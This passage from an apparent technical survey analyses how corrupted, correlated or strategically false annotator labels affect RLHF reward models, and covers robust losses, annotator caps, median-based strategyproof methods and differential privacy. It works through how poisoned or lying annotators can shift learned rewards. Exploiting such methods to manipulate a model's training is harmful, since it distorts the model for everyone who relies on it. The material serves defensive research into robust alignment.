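Taking the median across blocks can discard correct comparisons about rare subjects. If only five of 25 blocks contain comparisons about tax law, for example, the median will usually come from a block that has none, and the comparisons about tax law will not be used.

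### Guarantees for a fixed share of corruption

Some theorists seek a guarantee against the worst case, in which an attacker sees the whole data set and replaces a share ε of the records with anything, including the responses. The learner must still end up with a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do or write. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) studies this problem for a single learner. Its method fits a reward model together with a set of other rewards that the data cannot rule out, then picks a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

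In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (AISTATS 2026), Nika, Mandal and colleagues extend the problem to several agents, each with its own preference label in every record. They measure failure by the Nash gap, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Their guarantee depends on which policies the data cover.

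| What the data must cover | Solution sought | Guaranteed gap | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy of interest | Nash equilibrium | nearly proportional to ε | intractable |
| One equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it | Nash equilibrium | proportional to √ε | intractable |
| One equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it | coarse correlated equilibrium | proportional to √ε | quasi-polynomial time |

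A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker solution in which agents may follow a shared random signal and none gains by ignoring it. Quasi-polynomial time is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

Cutting the corrupted fraction ε from 1% to 0.25% shrinks an error bound proportional to ε by a factor of four, but one proportional to √ε by only a factor of two. More data doesn't bring either bound below these levels, because the number of corrupted comparisons grows with the data set.

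Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate the corruption. If 0.1% of all comparisons are bad and a topic accounts for 1% of the data, up to 10% of the comparisons on that topic may be bad. Flipping that many labels can turn a 60–40 preference into a tie. On a topic with only 0.1% of the data, every comparison may be bad, so no estimator can recover what the honest annotators thought. The best rate depends on the least realistic assumption, that the data cover every policy of interest. Few data sets for language models do, since a trained model may write responses unlike any in the comparisons.

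### Honest labels that surprise the model

A redescending loss discounts a judgement because the model did not predict it, but the model may be wrong. Suppose a developer continues training a model that has learned the wrong answer on some topic, with a gap of 6, and adds 100 honest comparisons that contradict it. Under DPO, these comparisons together have about 200 times the pull of one undecided comparison. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, they together have about 1/200 of the pull of one undecided comparison, so they have practically no effect on the model's error.

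Much therefore depends on where training starts. DPO normally begins with the new model equal to the starting model, so every gap is zero and every label has the same extra factor. At first Hölder-DPO behaves much like DPO, and labels lose their influence only after related comparisons have moved the model toward the opposite preference. This is a reasonable answer to the objection if the features are of similar size and most labels on each topic are right.

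The density power divergence fails if a few feature differences are extreme. For the earlier 1,000 clean comparisons plus one mislabelled comparison with a feature difference of 1,000, the loss at α = 0.5 is lowest at the correct weight of 1.00 but has a second minimum near −0.001. Gradient descent from zero, or from any weight below about 0.004, ends at this second minimum, which is as bad as the ordinary fit. At a weight of zero, the model gives both orderings of the extreme pair equal probability, so the pair keeps its full multiplier and its large feature difference outweighs the clean data.

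Starting the redescending loss from a Mallows-weighted fit solves this problem. The Mallows-weighted fit is convex and gives a weight of about 0.99, which the redescending loss then moves to 1.00. A neural network trained in full has no such safe starting point, because its features change during training.

Minority views are harder to protect. Fujisawa and colleagues say that their method takes the majority opinion as the target and treats deviations from it as noise. They defend this for tasks such as removing toxic language or following instructions, where most people share a standard. They consider it inappropriate and potentially harmful for forming opinions or deliberation, where they recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups.

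The density power divergence of Ghosh and Basu is a partial remedy. It gives both labels on a pair the same multiplier, so a 75–25 split still produces a reward gap of 1.10. But it protects a minority only where the model's features can represent the disagreement. If a small group judges one kind of response differently and the features cannot distinguish that kind from the rest, the model pools all the responses together, and the group's votes contradict its confident predictions.

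A developer can also use the loss to flag suspicious comparisons for review instead of deleting them. If its scores are no more reliable than the influence estimates that Min, Lee and colleagues checked, automatic deletion would discard nearly as many sound judgements as errors. Review is slower, and a reviewer who shares the majority's view may still mark honest dissent as error. To tell the two apart, a developer needs information that none of these losses uses, such as which annotator supplied each label.

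## When errors come from annotators and not from single comparisons

Even if each comparison has a limited effect on a reward model, an annotator's possible effect can still grow with the number of comparisons they supply. An annotator who supplies a share w of the data can corrupt all of that share, so the contamination fraction ε in the earlier bias bounds becomes w. Because those bounds are proportional to ε, the limit for someone who supplies 2,000 comparisons is 2,000 times the limit for someone who supplies one.

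### How much of the data one person supplies

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data for Anthropic's early assistant, an average of 4% each. The researchers assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, not on whether they agreed with others about which response was better, so someone who wrote fluently but had an odd idea of helpfulness could have passed.

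Some newer data sets spread the work much more widely. The Community Alignment data, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), come from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons, and the most prolific completed 249 conversations. Since at least half the annotators completed 26 or more, the most prolific one supplied at most about 0.5% of the conversations. MultiPref has four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) puts the number of annotators at 227, so each supplied 0.44% of the judgements on average.

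Specialised projects still rely on small groups of annotators. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 participants made 42,235 comparisons of images for a study of public space. If they had contributed equally, each would have supplied 5.6% of the comparisons. At the stated workload of about 750 comparisons per person in each of five batches, they would have made about 67,500, so presumably some people missed batches. A person who completed all five would have supplied about 8.9% of the actual total.

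The table applies the sharper Bradley-Terry bound, 4w/λ, to these shares. It assumes feature vectors of length at most 1 and λ = 0.1.

| Annotator | Share of the data | Largest possible change in a reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment, average | 0.03% | 0.01 |
| Community Alignment, most prolific | at most 0.5% | 0.2 |
| MultiPref, average | 0.44% | 0.18 |
| Anthropic 2022, average of the top 20 | 4% | 1.6 |
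| Urban images, equal shares | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| Urban images, all five batches | 8.9% | 3.6 |

A change of 1.6 can turn a 50–50 preference into 83–17. An annotator's overall share can also understate the risk on a particular subject. If the five countries contributed equally to Community Alignment, the most prolific annotator could have supplied up to 2.6% of the conversations from their own country.

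One person's errors also tend to be in the same direction. Suppose annotators make 10,000 comparisons between long and short responses, and honest opinion is evenly split. If 400 of the answers are coin tosses, the number favouring the long response will typically differ from 200 by about 10. If those 400 come from one annotator who always picks the longer response, all 400 favour it, 200 more than an even split would give. The long response then gets a reward 0.08 higher than the short one.

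The average error rate is a poor guide to ε when a few people label most of the data. Suppose each annotator has a 5% chance of being unreliable. If 20 people each label 4% of the data, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is unreliable, and an 8% chance that three or more are, which would affect at least 12% of the data. If the same error rate applied independently to 50,000 single comparisons, the share of bad comparisons would almost certainly be between 4.7% and 5.3%.

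### Repetition, disagreement and shared shifts

The kernel theorems assume independent draws from one distribution. Annotators can violate this assumption by repeating their own habits, by having different preferences, or by all shifting together. A remedy for one violation may not fix another.

In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, one annotator judged the same 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 89.7% of them, while different annotators agreed on 66.9% on average. A second vote from the same person therefore adds much less evidence about what people in general prefer than a vote from someone new, although the 89.7% figure comes from only one annotator.

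An annotator's habits also carry over from one pair to another. Let ρ be the correlation between two of the same annotator's judgements on different pairs, beyond what the pairs themselves explain. The average of m judgements by one person then has 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if the judgements were independent. If annotators choose the longer response 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between people, ρ is 0.01. With 2,000 comparisons per person, even this small correlation makes the variance about 21 times as large. The 40,000 comparisons from 20 such people therefore contain as much information about annotators in general as about 1,900 independent ones, and more comparisons from the same 20 people cannot raise this above 2,000.

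Removing a few bad annotators may not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators to exclude.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on MultiPref and found that the two pools disagreed substantially on individual items but ranked the six language models identically. On a ten-model leaderboard, the same disagreement would have changed the order with a probability of 0.86. A reward model learns from the individual items, so matching leaderboards are weak evidence that two pools would train similar reward models.

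Pairwise data may not show which preferences annotators hold. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, although everyone's middle choice is now a instead of b. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. In the example, a developer could also tell the two groups of annotators apart by having each annotator judge all three pairs and recording which judgments came from the same person.

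When all annotators shift in the same direction, the shift creates no disagreement among them that could reveal it. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", and the researchers presume that this made the models somewhat more honest. A misleading instruction would affect the data just as effectively. If an ambiguous guideline raises every annotator's chance of choosing the longer response from 50% to 55%, the reward gap grows by 0.20, whether the pool has 20 people or 20,000.

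### Qualitative robustness for dependent data

The bias bounds hold even when the errors are related. Hampel defined qualitative robustness for independent observations, so that definition has to be extended. *Robustness of Estimators on Stationary Observations* (Papantoni-Kazakos and Gray, 1979) extends it to stationary ergodic processes, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time and can be learned from a single long run. In 1980, Bustos proposed a more general definition that compares the distributions of whole data sets instead of single observations.

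That requires a distance between data sets. Boente, Fraiman and Yohai (1987), in *Qualitative Robustness for Stochastic Processes*, defined suitable distances. In the version used since, two data sets are within ε of each other if at most a share ε of their records differ by ε or more. Strohriegl (2018), in *On Robustness and Consistency of Support Vector Machines for non-i.i.d. Observations*, shows that under the ordinary Euclidean distance, a single extreme value puts two data sets far apart, so the definition of robustness doesn't cover extreme values and even the sample mean counts as robust.

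Strohriegl and Hable (2016), in *Qualitative robustness of estimators on stochastic processes*, generalise Hampel's theorem to this setting. They require the empirical distribution of the clean data, which gives each record equal weight, to converge in probability to one fixed distribution as the data grow. Hampel's original proof uses independence only to obtain this convergence, so the conditions on the estimator stay the same. Kernel pairwise learners with a bounded, continuous kernel and a fixed λ therefore still qualify, as do Bradley-Terry fits with bounded, continuous features.

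Cox's 1981 result for stationary ergodic processes is a special case. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (Zähle, 2014) gives another version of the theorem for data whose dependence fades over time. This version requires identically distributed records, and the contaminated data must converge too. Strohriegl and Hable's theorem puts no such condition on the contaminated data.

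Their condition allows some drift. A weekly cycle averages out, and the data converge to the new distribution after a single permanent change of guidelines. The condition fails if a developer alternates between two guidelines for 1,000 comparisons, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on, because the share of comparisons collected under the first guideline keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Data can also satisfy the condition and converge to a bad distribution, for example when all annotators follow the same bad instruction.

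### A fixed pool of annotators

Whether clustered data meet the condition depends on what the developer treats as random. Suppose the developer treats 20 particular annotators as fixed, and each has stable preferences, judges every pair independently and supplies a stable share of the comparisons. The empirical distribution then converges to the mixture of their 20 distributions, weighted by those shares, so the theorem applies.

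If the 20 annotators are a random draw from a larger population, the limit depends on who was hired. Fernández, Ferri and Vázquez (2017) prove in *Asymptotic Stability of Empirical Processes and Related Functionals* that the empirical distribution of stationary data converges, in general, to a random limit. Suppose 30% of all possible annotators prefer short answers. Across random pools of 20, that share has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, however many comparisons each person makes. The condition fails because the limit differs from pool to pool.

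Strohriegl's work gives a test for whether there are enough annotators. If the average distribution of the data stabilizes, convergence follows when the dependence between two records, averaged over all pairs, goes to zero. If annotators work independently of each other, only pairs from the same person contribute to this average. Two records chosen at random come from the same person with probability Σ w_k², where w_k is the share of annotator k, so the test requires this sum to go to zero as the data grow. The inverse of the sum is an effective number of annotators, which must grow without limit. It is 18 for 18 equal shares, and at most about 31 for Anthropic's 2022 data, no matter how many other people supplied the remaining 20%.

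A weaker guarantee holds for a small random pool of annotators. Fernández and colleagues show that if an estimator is uniformly continuous, a small change in the distribution of the random limit causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate in large samples, provided that the same events are impossible under both distributions of the limit. This describes how estimates vary across all the pools a developer might have hired, but the pool actually hired may still be far from the population.

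Even where the full theorem applies, it may not protect against one bad annotator. Qualitative robustness means that some small amount of contamination is harmless, but it doesn't specify how much. If 20 annotators each label an equal share of the comparisons, one bad annotator means 5% contamination. If the harmless amount is only 1%, the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

### Resampling comparisons or people

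The bootstrap has similar limits. In *On the Stability of Bootstrap Estimators*, Christmann, Salibían-Barrera and Van Aelst (2011) proved that the bootstrap distribution of a support vector machine is qualitatively robust for independent draws from a compact space. *Qualitative robustness for bootstrap approximations* (Strohriegl, 2018) extends this result to independent records with different distributions, provided that the empirical distribution converges with probability 1 and the contaminated records are also independent. The extension covers a fixed pool of annotators with stable preferences, but not annotators drawn at random, because each annotator's habits make their records dependent.

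For dependent data, Strohriegl uses the moving block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive records to preserve the dependence within them. The theorems require dependence to fade as records get further apart. They also require block length to grow more slowly than the cube root of the sample size for single numbers, or its square root for vectors. For a million records, those roots are 100 and 1,000. An annotator with a 4% share supplies 40,000 records, and their habits persist throughout, so neither theorem applies.

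A developer can resample whole annotators instead of single comparisons. In the example with ρ = 0.01 and 2,000 comparisons per annotator, resampling single comparisons understates the standard error by a factor of about 4.6. Resampling annotators corrects this on average, but the result is rough with only 20 annotators, and these theorems do not cover this method.

### Honest disagreement and the Borda count

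Much of what looks like annotator error is a difference of opinion. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made the judgement. They prove that when hidden context is present, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule.

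The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a separate score for each response and a small penalty. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b, with p(a, a) = ½. Setting the gradient to zero gives, for each response a,

Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) + c r(a),

where c > 0 comes from the penalty. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so the response with the larger left side has the higher score. Dividing the left side by the number of responses gives the Borda count, the average share of votes a response wins.

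Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each of the others 60–40, and b always beats c. The Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.63 for b and 0.30 for c, so b comes first even though most annotators rank a first. Without a penalty, the fit puts b 0.31 above a. A direct vote between the two would put a 0.41 above b.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real training obscures this rule, because the comparisons are sparse and the scores share parameters. The fit also depends on which pairs are compared, even when the annotators are the same and equally honest. If nine tenths of the comparisons in the example are between a and b, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the fit puts a 0.35 above b.

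Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions assistant have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the information benefits the 20% who need it by 10 units and makes everyone else 1 unit worse off, the average benefit is 1.2, but the vote is 80–20 against including it and the reward gap is −1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. The Borda order matches it when the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions.

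Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, which mix comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. In one version, the response explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two parts separately, so the method can detect that a hidden factor affected the comparisons.

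They also tested prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of them. Another version of their model did so on 32.1% when ranking answers in the usual way, but on only 13.4% when ranking them by the lowest 1% of each distribution, so the improvement came from ranking disputed answers more cautiously. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

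### What the clean distribution means

An influence function starts from a distribution P that is treated as clean. P is the data without the errors if annotators differ only because of errors, but the developer has to choose P when they honestly disagree. It could be the mixture of whichever annotators are in the pool, the judgements the eventual users would make, or an expert's judgements.

Let P be the pooled comparisons from all annotators. The influence of giving annotator k slightly more weight is H⁻¹ times the average of (y − p)x over that person's comparisons. Weighted by each annotator's share of the pool, these influences sum to zero, because the average gradient over the pool is zero at the fit. So unless every annotator's average gradient is zero, some annotators pull the fit one way and others pull it back, and the pooled fit may match none of them. *PEBS* (2026) makes this point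 about reward models that drop the annotator's identity, which end up fitting an average annotator who does not exist.

Suppose 20 annotators each label the same number of comparisons, and 15 always prefer a while five always prefer b. The fitted gap is 1.10, as for the earlier 75–25 record. The influence is 1.33 for each annotator who prefers a and −4 for each who prefers b. Deleting one of the 15 lowers the gap by 0.07, while deleting one of the five raises it by 0.22. Each annotator in the minority looks three times as influential as one in the majority, even though nobody made a mistake.

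Whether deleting a dissenter reduces the bias depends on P. If 40% of the eventual users prefer b, the correct gap is 0.41, and the deletion moves the fitted gap further from it, to 1.32. If P is an expert who nearly always prefers a, the same deletion reduces the bias. The formula gives the size of the move in both cases, but it can't be used to determine which case applies.

### Limiting each person's share

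Limiting each person's influence requires records of who judged what. *Whose Gold?* reports that few data sets with several judgements per item keep such records. HelpSteer2, for instance, has no annotator identities. In a small sample, including enough comparisons from one person to learn their habits also raises that person's share of the data. *ResponseRank* keeps each annotator's records together by sampling whole annotators until it reaches the desired amount of data. A 10% sample of MultiPref drawn this way would contain about 23 people, with an average share of 4.4%, compared with 0.44% in the full data set.

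The simplest design caps the number of comparisons used from each annotator. If 20 people each supply 2,000 comparisons and 200 others each supply 50, a cap of 200 per person discards 72% of the 50,000 comparisons. A gentler option keeps every comparison but divides its weight by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number its annotator supplied. The table shows how many independent comparisons would give the same precision about annotators in general.

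| Design | Largest share | Equivalent number if ρ = 0 | Equivalent number if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons count equally | 4% | 50,000 | 2,900 |
| Cap of 200 per person | 1.4% | 14,000 | 7,300 |
| Weights set for ρ = 0.01 | 1.1% | 16,200 | 8,600 |

The cap discards most of the data but more than doubles the precision if ρ is 0.01, and it improves precision whenever ρ exceeds about 0.002. The weights improve precision more and also lower the largest share. Both designs assume that each account belongs to a different person, which is not always true. For example, the *WorldJen* annotator who judged 750 pairs twice used separate accounts, though for a legitimate test.

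A developer can also learn the weights from the data. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a model by Jin and colleagues in which annotator u prefers i to j with probability σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where s_i is the score of item i. An unreliable annotator gets a γ_u near zero and hardly affects the scores. But the label part of the influence formula becomes γ_u(y − p), which is bounded by γ_u instead of 1. If all of an annotator's choices agree with the fitted order, the best-fitting γ_u is infinite, so bounded influence requires a ceiling on γ_u. The model also treats a consistent dissenter as unreliable, because it uses one set of scores for everybody.

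Refitting without each annotator in turn measures each person's actual effect. This takes 20 fits for 20 people, which is feasible even for many neural reward models, but a pool of 3,603 would need influence estimates. As with similar comparisons, when two annotators share a misunderstanding, removing either one can change little because the other's answers remain. Deletion can also understate the damage a person could do, as it can for single comparisons. In the pool of 20, deleting one annotator in the majority lowers the gap by 0.07, but reversing all of that person's answers would have lowered it by 0.25.

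A stronger approach, which theorists study as learning from untrusted batches, treats each annotator's answers as a batch and allows some batches to be arbitrary. Suppose 100 annotators each judge 400 similar pairs, and honest ones choose the longer response 60% of the time. If ten dishonest annotators always choose the longer response, the pooled rate rises to 64%. The median of the 100 individual rates rises to only about 60.3%, because honest annotators' rates, each based on 400 answers, lie close together.

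The median's advantage shrinks when honest annotators' true rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the same ten annotators move the median by about 2 points, half the shift in the pooled figure. The median also changes whose preferences count. In the pool of 15 and five, the median annotator always prefers a, so the five who disagree have no effect on the result.

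## When annotators label strategically

A strategic annotator misreports their preferences to get a model that suits them better. A careless annotator has no such aim, and a saboteur wants the model to be worse for everyone. People who rig votes on Chatbot Arena to promote a model are strategic in this sense. Because strategic annotators lie only when they gain from it, a developer can in principle deter them by removing the gain, but this would not stop saboteurs or reduce carelessness.

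### How an annotator gains by lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators who each judge n comparisons. The developer chooses the pairs, so annotators control only their labels. Annotator i's true reward for a response with features φ is θ_i·φ, where the weights θ_i have length at most B. An honest annotator's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with that reward. A strategic annotator picks false weights and labels according to the same model with those weights instead.

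Each annotator's utility is the average true reward they get from the final policy. The developer wants to maximise welfare, the average utility over all annotators. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can raise their expected utility by using false weights, whatever labels the others supply. It is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise that utility by at most ε.

One of their examples has two annotators and two responses. Response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0). Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. The total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a developer who adds up the rewards picks a, which gives annotator 1 a utility of 0.5. But if annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75. The developer then picks b, and annotator 1 gets 0.75. The lie is hard to see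 in the labels, because an honest annotator 1 would choose a over b in 44% of comparisons and a dishonest one would in 32%.

In another example, one annotator lies for a small gain and makes everyone else much worse off. Suppose ten annotators each get a reward of about 1 from response a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Response b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims a weight of 10 on that feature, b has the higher total reported reward. The eleventh annotator gains 0.01, and the total true reward falls from about 10 to 0.01.

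This lie works because the method fits each annotator's reward separately and accepts weights up to 10, while the honest annotators' weights are 1. If the developer capped the weights at 1, the liar could add at most 1 to b's total. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit has a similar cap, because each comparison counts once however strongly the annotator claims to feel. In this example, an eleventh annotator who always chose b would lower the pooled reward gap from 0.89 to 0.68, and a would still win.

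Annotators can still have an incentive to lie when their comparisons are pooled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces one such incentive to the Borda count, which a pooled fit implicitly uses. In the earlier Borda example, 60% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, so the Borda count puts b first. If just over a third of the larger group pretend to prefer c to b, a comes first instead.

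### The price of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof treats reward learning as an election. It uses one prompt and gives each possible response its own feature, so annotators can rank the responses in any order. Each annotator's favourite has a reward of 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost 0. If a learning method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule it defines on these rankings. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule must either always pick one particular voter's favourite or only ever pick from one fixed pair of alternatives.

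Either kind of rule can lead to low welfare. Suppose the rule always follows voter 1, who ranks a first and b second, while all the others rank b first and a last. The rule picks a, which has a welfare of about 1/k, although b would have given nearly 1. If the rule can only pick from a fixed pair, welfare can be close to zero, because all the voters may agree that two other responses are best.

For randomised policies, the proof relies on Gibbard's result that a strategyproof voting rule must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. In the difficult case, every voter has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. The shared choice is worth nearly 1 on average, and any one voter's favourite only about 1/k. The proof for randomised policies is less secure because it treats the learning method as a rule that uses only rankings, while a real method can also use how strongly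 annotators feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes characterising all strategyproof lotteries for voters whose preferences vary in strength as a long-standing open problem.

With 20 annotators, the guarantee is at most 5% of the best welfare. If rewards are never negative, picking an annotator at random and adopting their favourite policy achieves this. Nobody gains by lying, and each of the k annotators has a 1/k chance of getting their own best outcome.

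Wojtowicz and colleagues study such random dictatorships with a different measure of utility, which compares the model's choice between two responses with a coin toss. Utilities can then be negative, and a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. The researchers also fitted preferences to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. On these data, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare. But for language model responses, with 2,387 annotators, both the random dictatorship and pooled RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

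They also find a case in which pooled RLHF is itself strategyproof. Suppose the model picks between two responses at random, using its fitted probabilities, and the mix of pairs is the same in deployment as in training. Everyone's expected utility is then the same as if the model drew a random annotator for each pair and copied their choice. If honest annotators always choose the response they prefer, no annotator can gain by lying.

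Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model sometimes choose the response they like less, and they would gain by always choosing the one they prefer. Doing so counts as misreporting under Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition, although few people would call it a lie. The result also depends on the model answering at random, and it no longer holds if the developer uses the fitted rewards to pick one winner, as in the Borda example.

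### A median of the annotators' fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method, the pessimistic median of maximum likelihood estimates. It fits Bradley-Terry weights to each annotator's comparisons separately and builds a confidence region around each fit. For every way of picking one set of weights from each region, it takes the median of each weight across annotators. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over these medians is highest.

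The median discourages lying because a false report can only move it away from what the annotator wants. Suppose an annotator wants more of some feature, but the median weight on that feature is negative. Their true weight is already above the median, so reporting a larger one changes nothing, and reporting a negative one either lowers the median or leaves it unchanged.

With several features, this argument requires that the policy can set the average of each feature independently, anywhere within a fixed range. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight. Without this assumption, an annotator can benefit from lying. Take the responses a and b from the example with two annotators, and suppose three annotators have weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so a wins by 0.45 to 0.375. Annotator 1 prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to them, compared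 with 0.70 for a. If they claim a weight of 0 on the second feature, its median falls to 0 and b wins by 0.375 to 0.25. Features of real text constrain each other. For example, a model cannot make its answers as short as possible and also include as many examples as possible.

Under the assumption, the gain from lying is with high probability at most a constant times κ√(d/n), up to logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The coefficient κ measures how well the annotator's comparisons cover all possible policies, including bad ones, because a lie might lead to any of them. If the features range from −1 to 1 and the feature differences are uncorrelated and have variance 1, κ is √d and the bound grows as d/√n. With 2,000 comparisons, d/√n is 0.34 for 15 features and 92 for 4,096. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially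 with the range of the rewards. The guarantee is therefore meaningful for a short list of features but not for the hidden states of a language model.

The bound on lost welfare has two terms, of order √(d/k) and k√(d/n). The k√(d/n) term comes from errors in the fits. To keep it constant as the pool grows from 20 annotators to 200, n, the number of comparisons each annotator supplies, has to grow 100-fold. The √(d/k) term comes from using the median in place of the mean. The proof assumes that the two converge as annotators are added, which is true if the annotators' weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators have a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −3. The median is 1 in any large pool, but the mean is −0.6, so the method maximises a feature that lowers average utility.

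### From a shift in rewards to a shift in behaviour

Bounding each annotator's influence is another way to limit the gain from lying, but how well it works depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Suppose one annotator can shift every reward by at most δ. If the developer always picks the response with the highest reward, a tiny δ may be enough to change the policy completely. For example, if the rewards are 1.00 for a and 0.99 for b, an annotator who can shift each by 0.01 can reverse the choice.

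The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref, prevents such jumps, because it makes the optimal probability of a response y proportional to π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β). The shift changes this expression by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). It changes the sum that normalises the probabilities by at most the same factor, so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2δ/β). If the annotator's utility lies between 0 and U, lying can therefore gain them at most

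(e^(2δ/β) − 1) U.

With β = 0.1, this is 22% of U when δ = 0.01 and more than six times U when δ = 0.1, so in the second case it sets no limit.

The same policy satisfies a tighter bound. The odds of any set of responses against all the others change by a factor of at most e^(2δ/β). A change of that size raises a probability the most when it moves the probability from below one half to the same distance above, an increase of tanh(δ/(2β)). Expected utility is an average of the probabilities that utility exceeds t, so the gain is at most U tanh(δ/(2β)).

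| Largest shift in any reward, δ | Simple limit on the gain, β = 0.1 | Sharper limit on the gain, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% of U | 0.5% of U |
| 0.01 | 22% of U | 5% of U |
| 0.1 | none | 46% of U |
| 1 | none | almost all of U |

Here we can replace 2δ with the previous section's limits on how far one annotator can move a reward difference, which assume features of length at most 1 and λ = 0.1. An average annotator in the Community Alignment data could move a difference by at most 0.01 and so gain at most 2.5% of U. For the most prolific annotator, the limits are 0.2 and 46%. For an average member of the group of 20 who supplied most of Anthropic's early data, the limit on the reward difference is 1.6, which allows a gain of almost all of U. No δ is known for a neural reward model trained in full, so the argument gives no limit for it.

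A developer can lower the gain by raising β, but this weakens the training. At δ = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the limit from 46% to 5%, but training then multiplies the odds of a response with a reward advantage of 1 by only 2.7 instead of 22,000. The protection disappears if the developer samples many responses and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

### Privacy and approximate truthfulness

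This reasoning comes from privacy research. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) pointed out that people with little effect on an outcome have little reason to lie about their preferences. The paper's exponential mechanism picks each outcome with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) observes that the penalised policy is the same mechanism with the extra factor π_ref, and proves that it is differentially private with ε = 2δ/β.

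For a Bradley-Terry fit with linear features, Zhang and colleagues also bound the effect of changing one label on a single sampled response:

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) c d/(nβ).

Here n is the total number of comparisons, and c is smaller when the comparisons cover the features more evenly. With B = 1, c = 1, 15 features, 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, ε is 0.025, so one label hardly matters. But the limits add up over labels, so for an annotator who supplied 2,000 labels, ε is 50, which is too large a limit to rule anything out.

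Privacy also weakens with each response the model generates, since each one may reveal a little more about the data. The incentive to lie depends less on the number of responses. An annotator who cares about the average response gains no more per response by lying when the model generates a million responses than when it generates one. The number does matter to an annotator who cares whether the model ever produces a certain statement.

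Pai and Roth (2013) note in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* that privacy also limits what groups can gain, while strategyproofness generally does not. The ε for a group of m people is at most m times the ε for one. The limit for ten annotators who can each shift rewards by 0.01 is therefore the same as for one who can shift them by 0.1. In the table, that limit is 46% of U.

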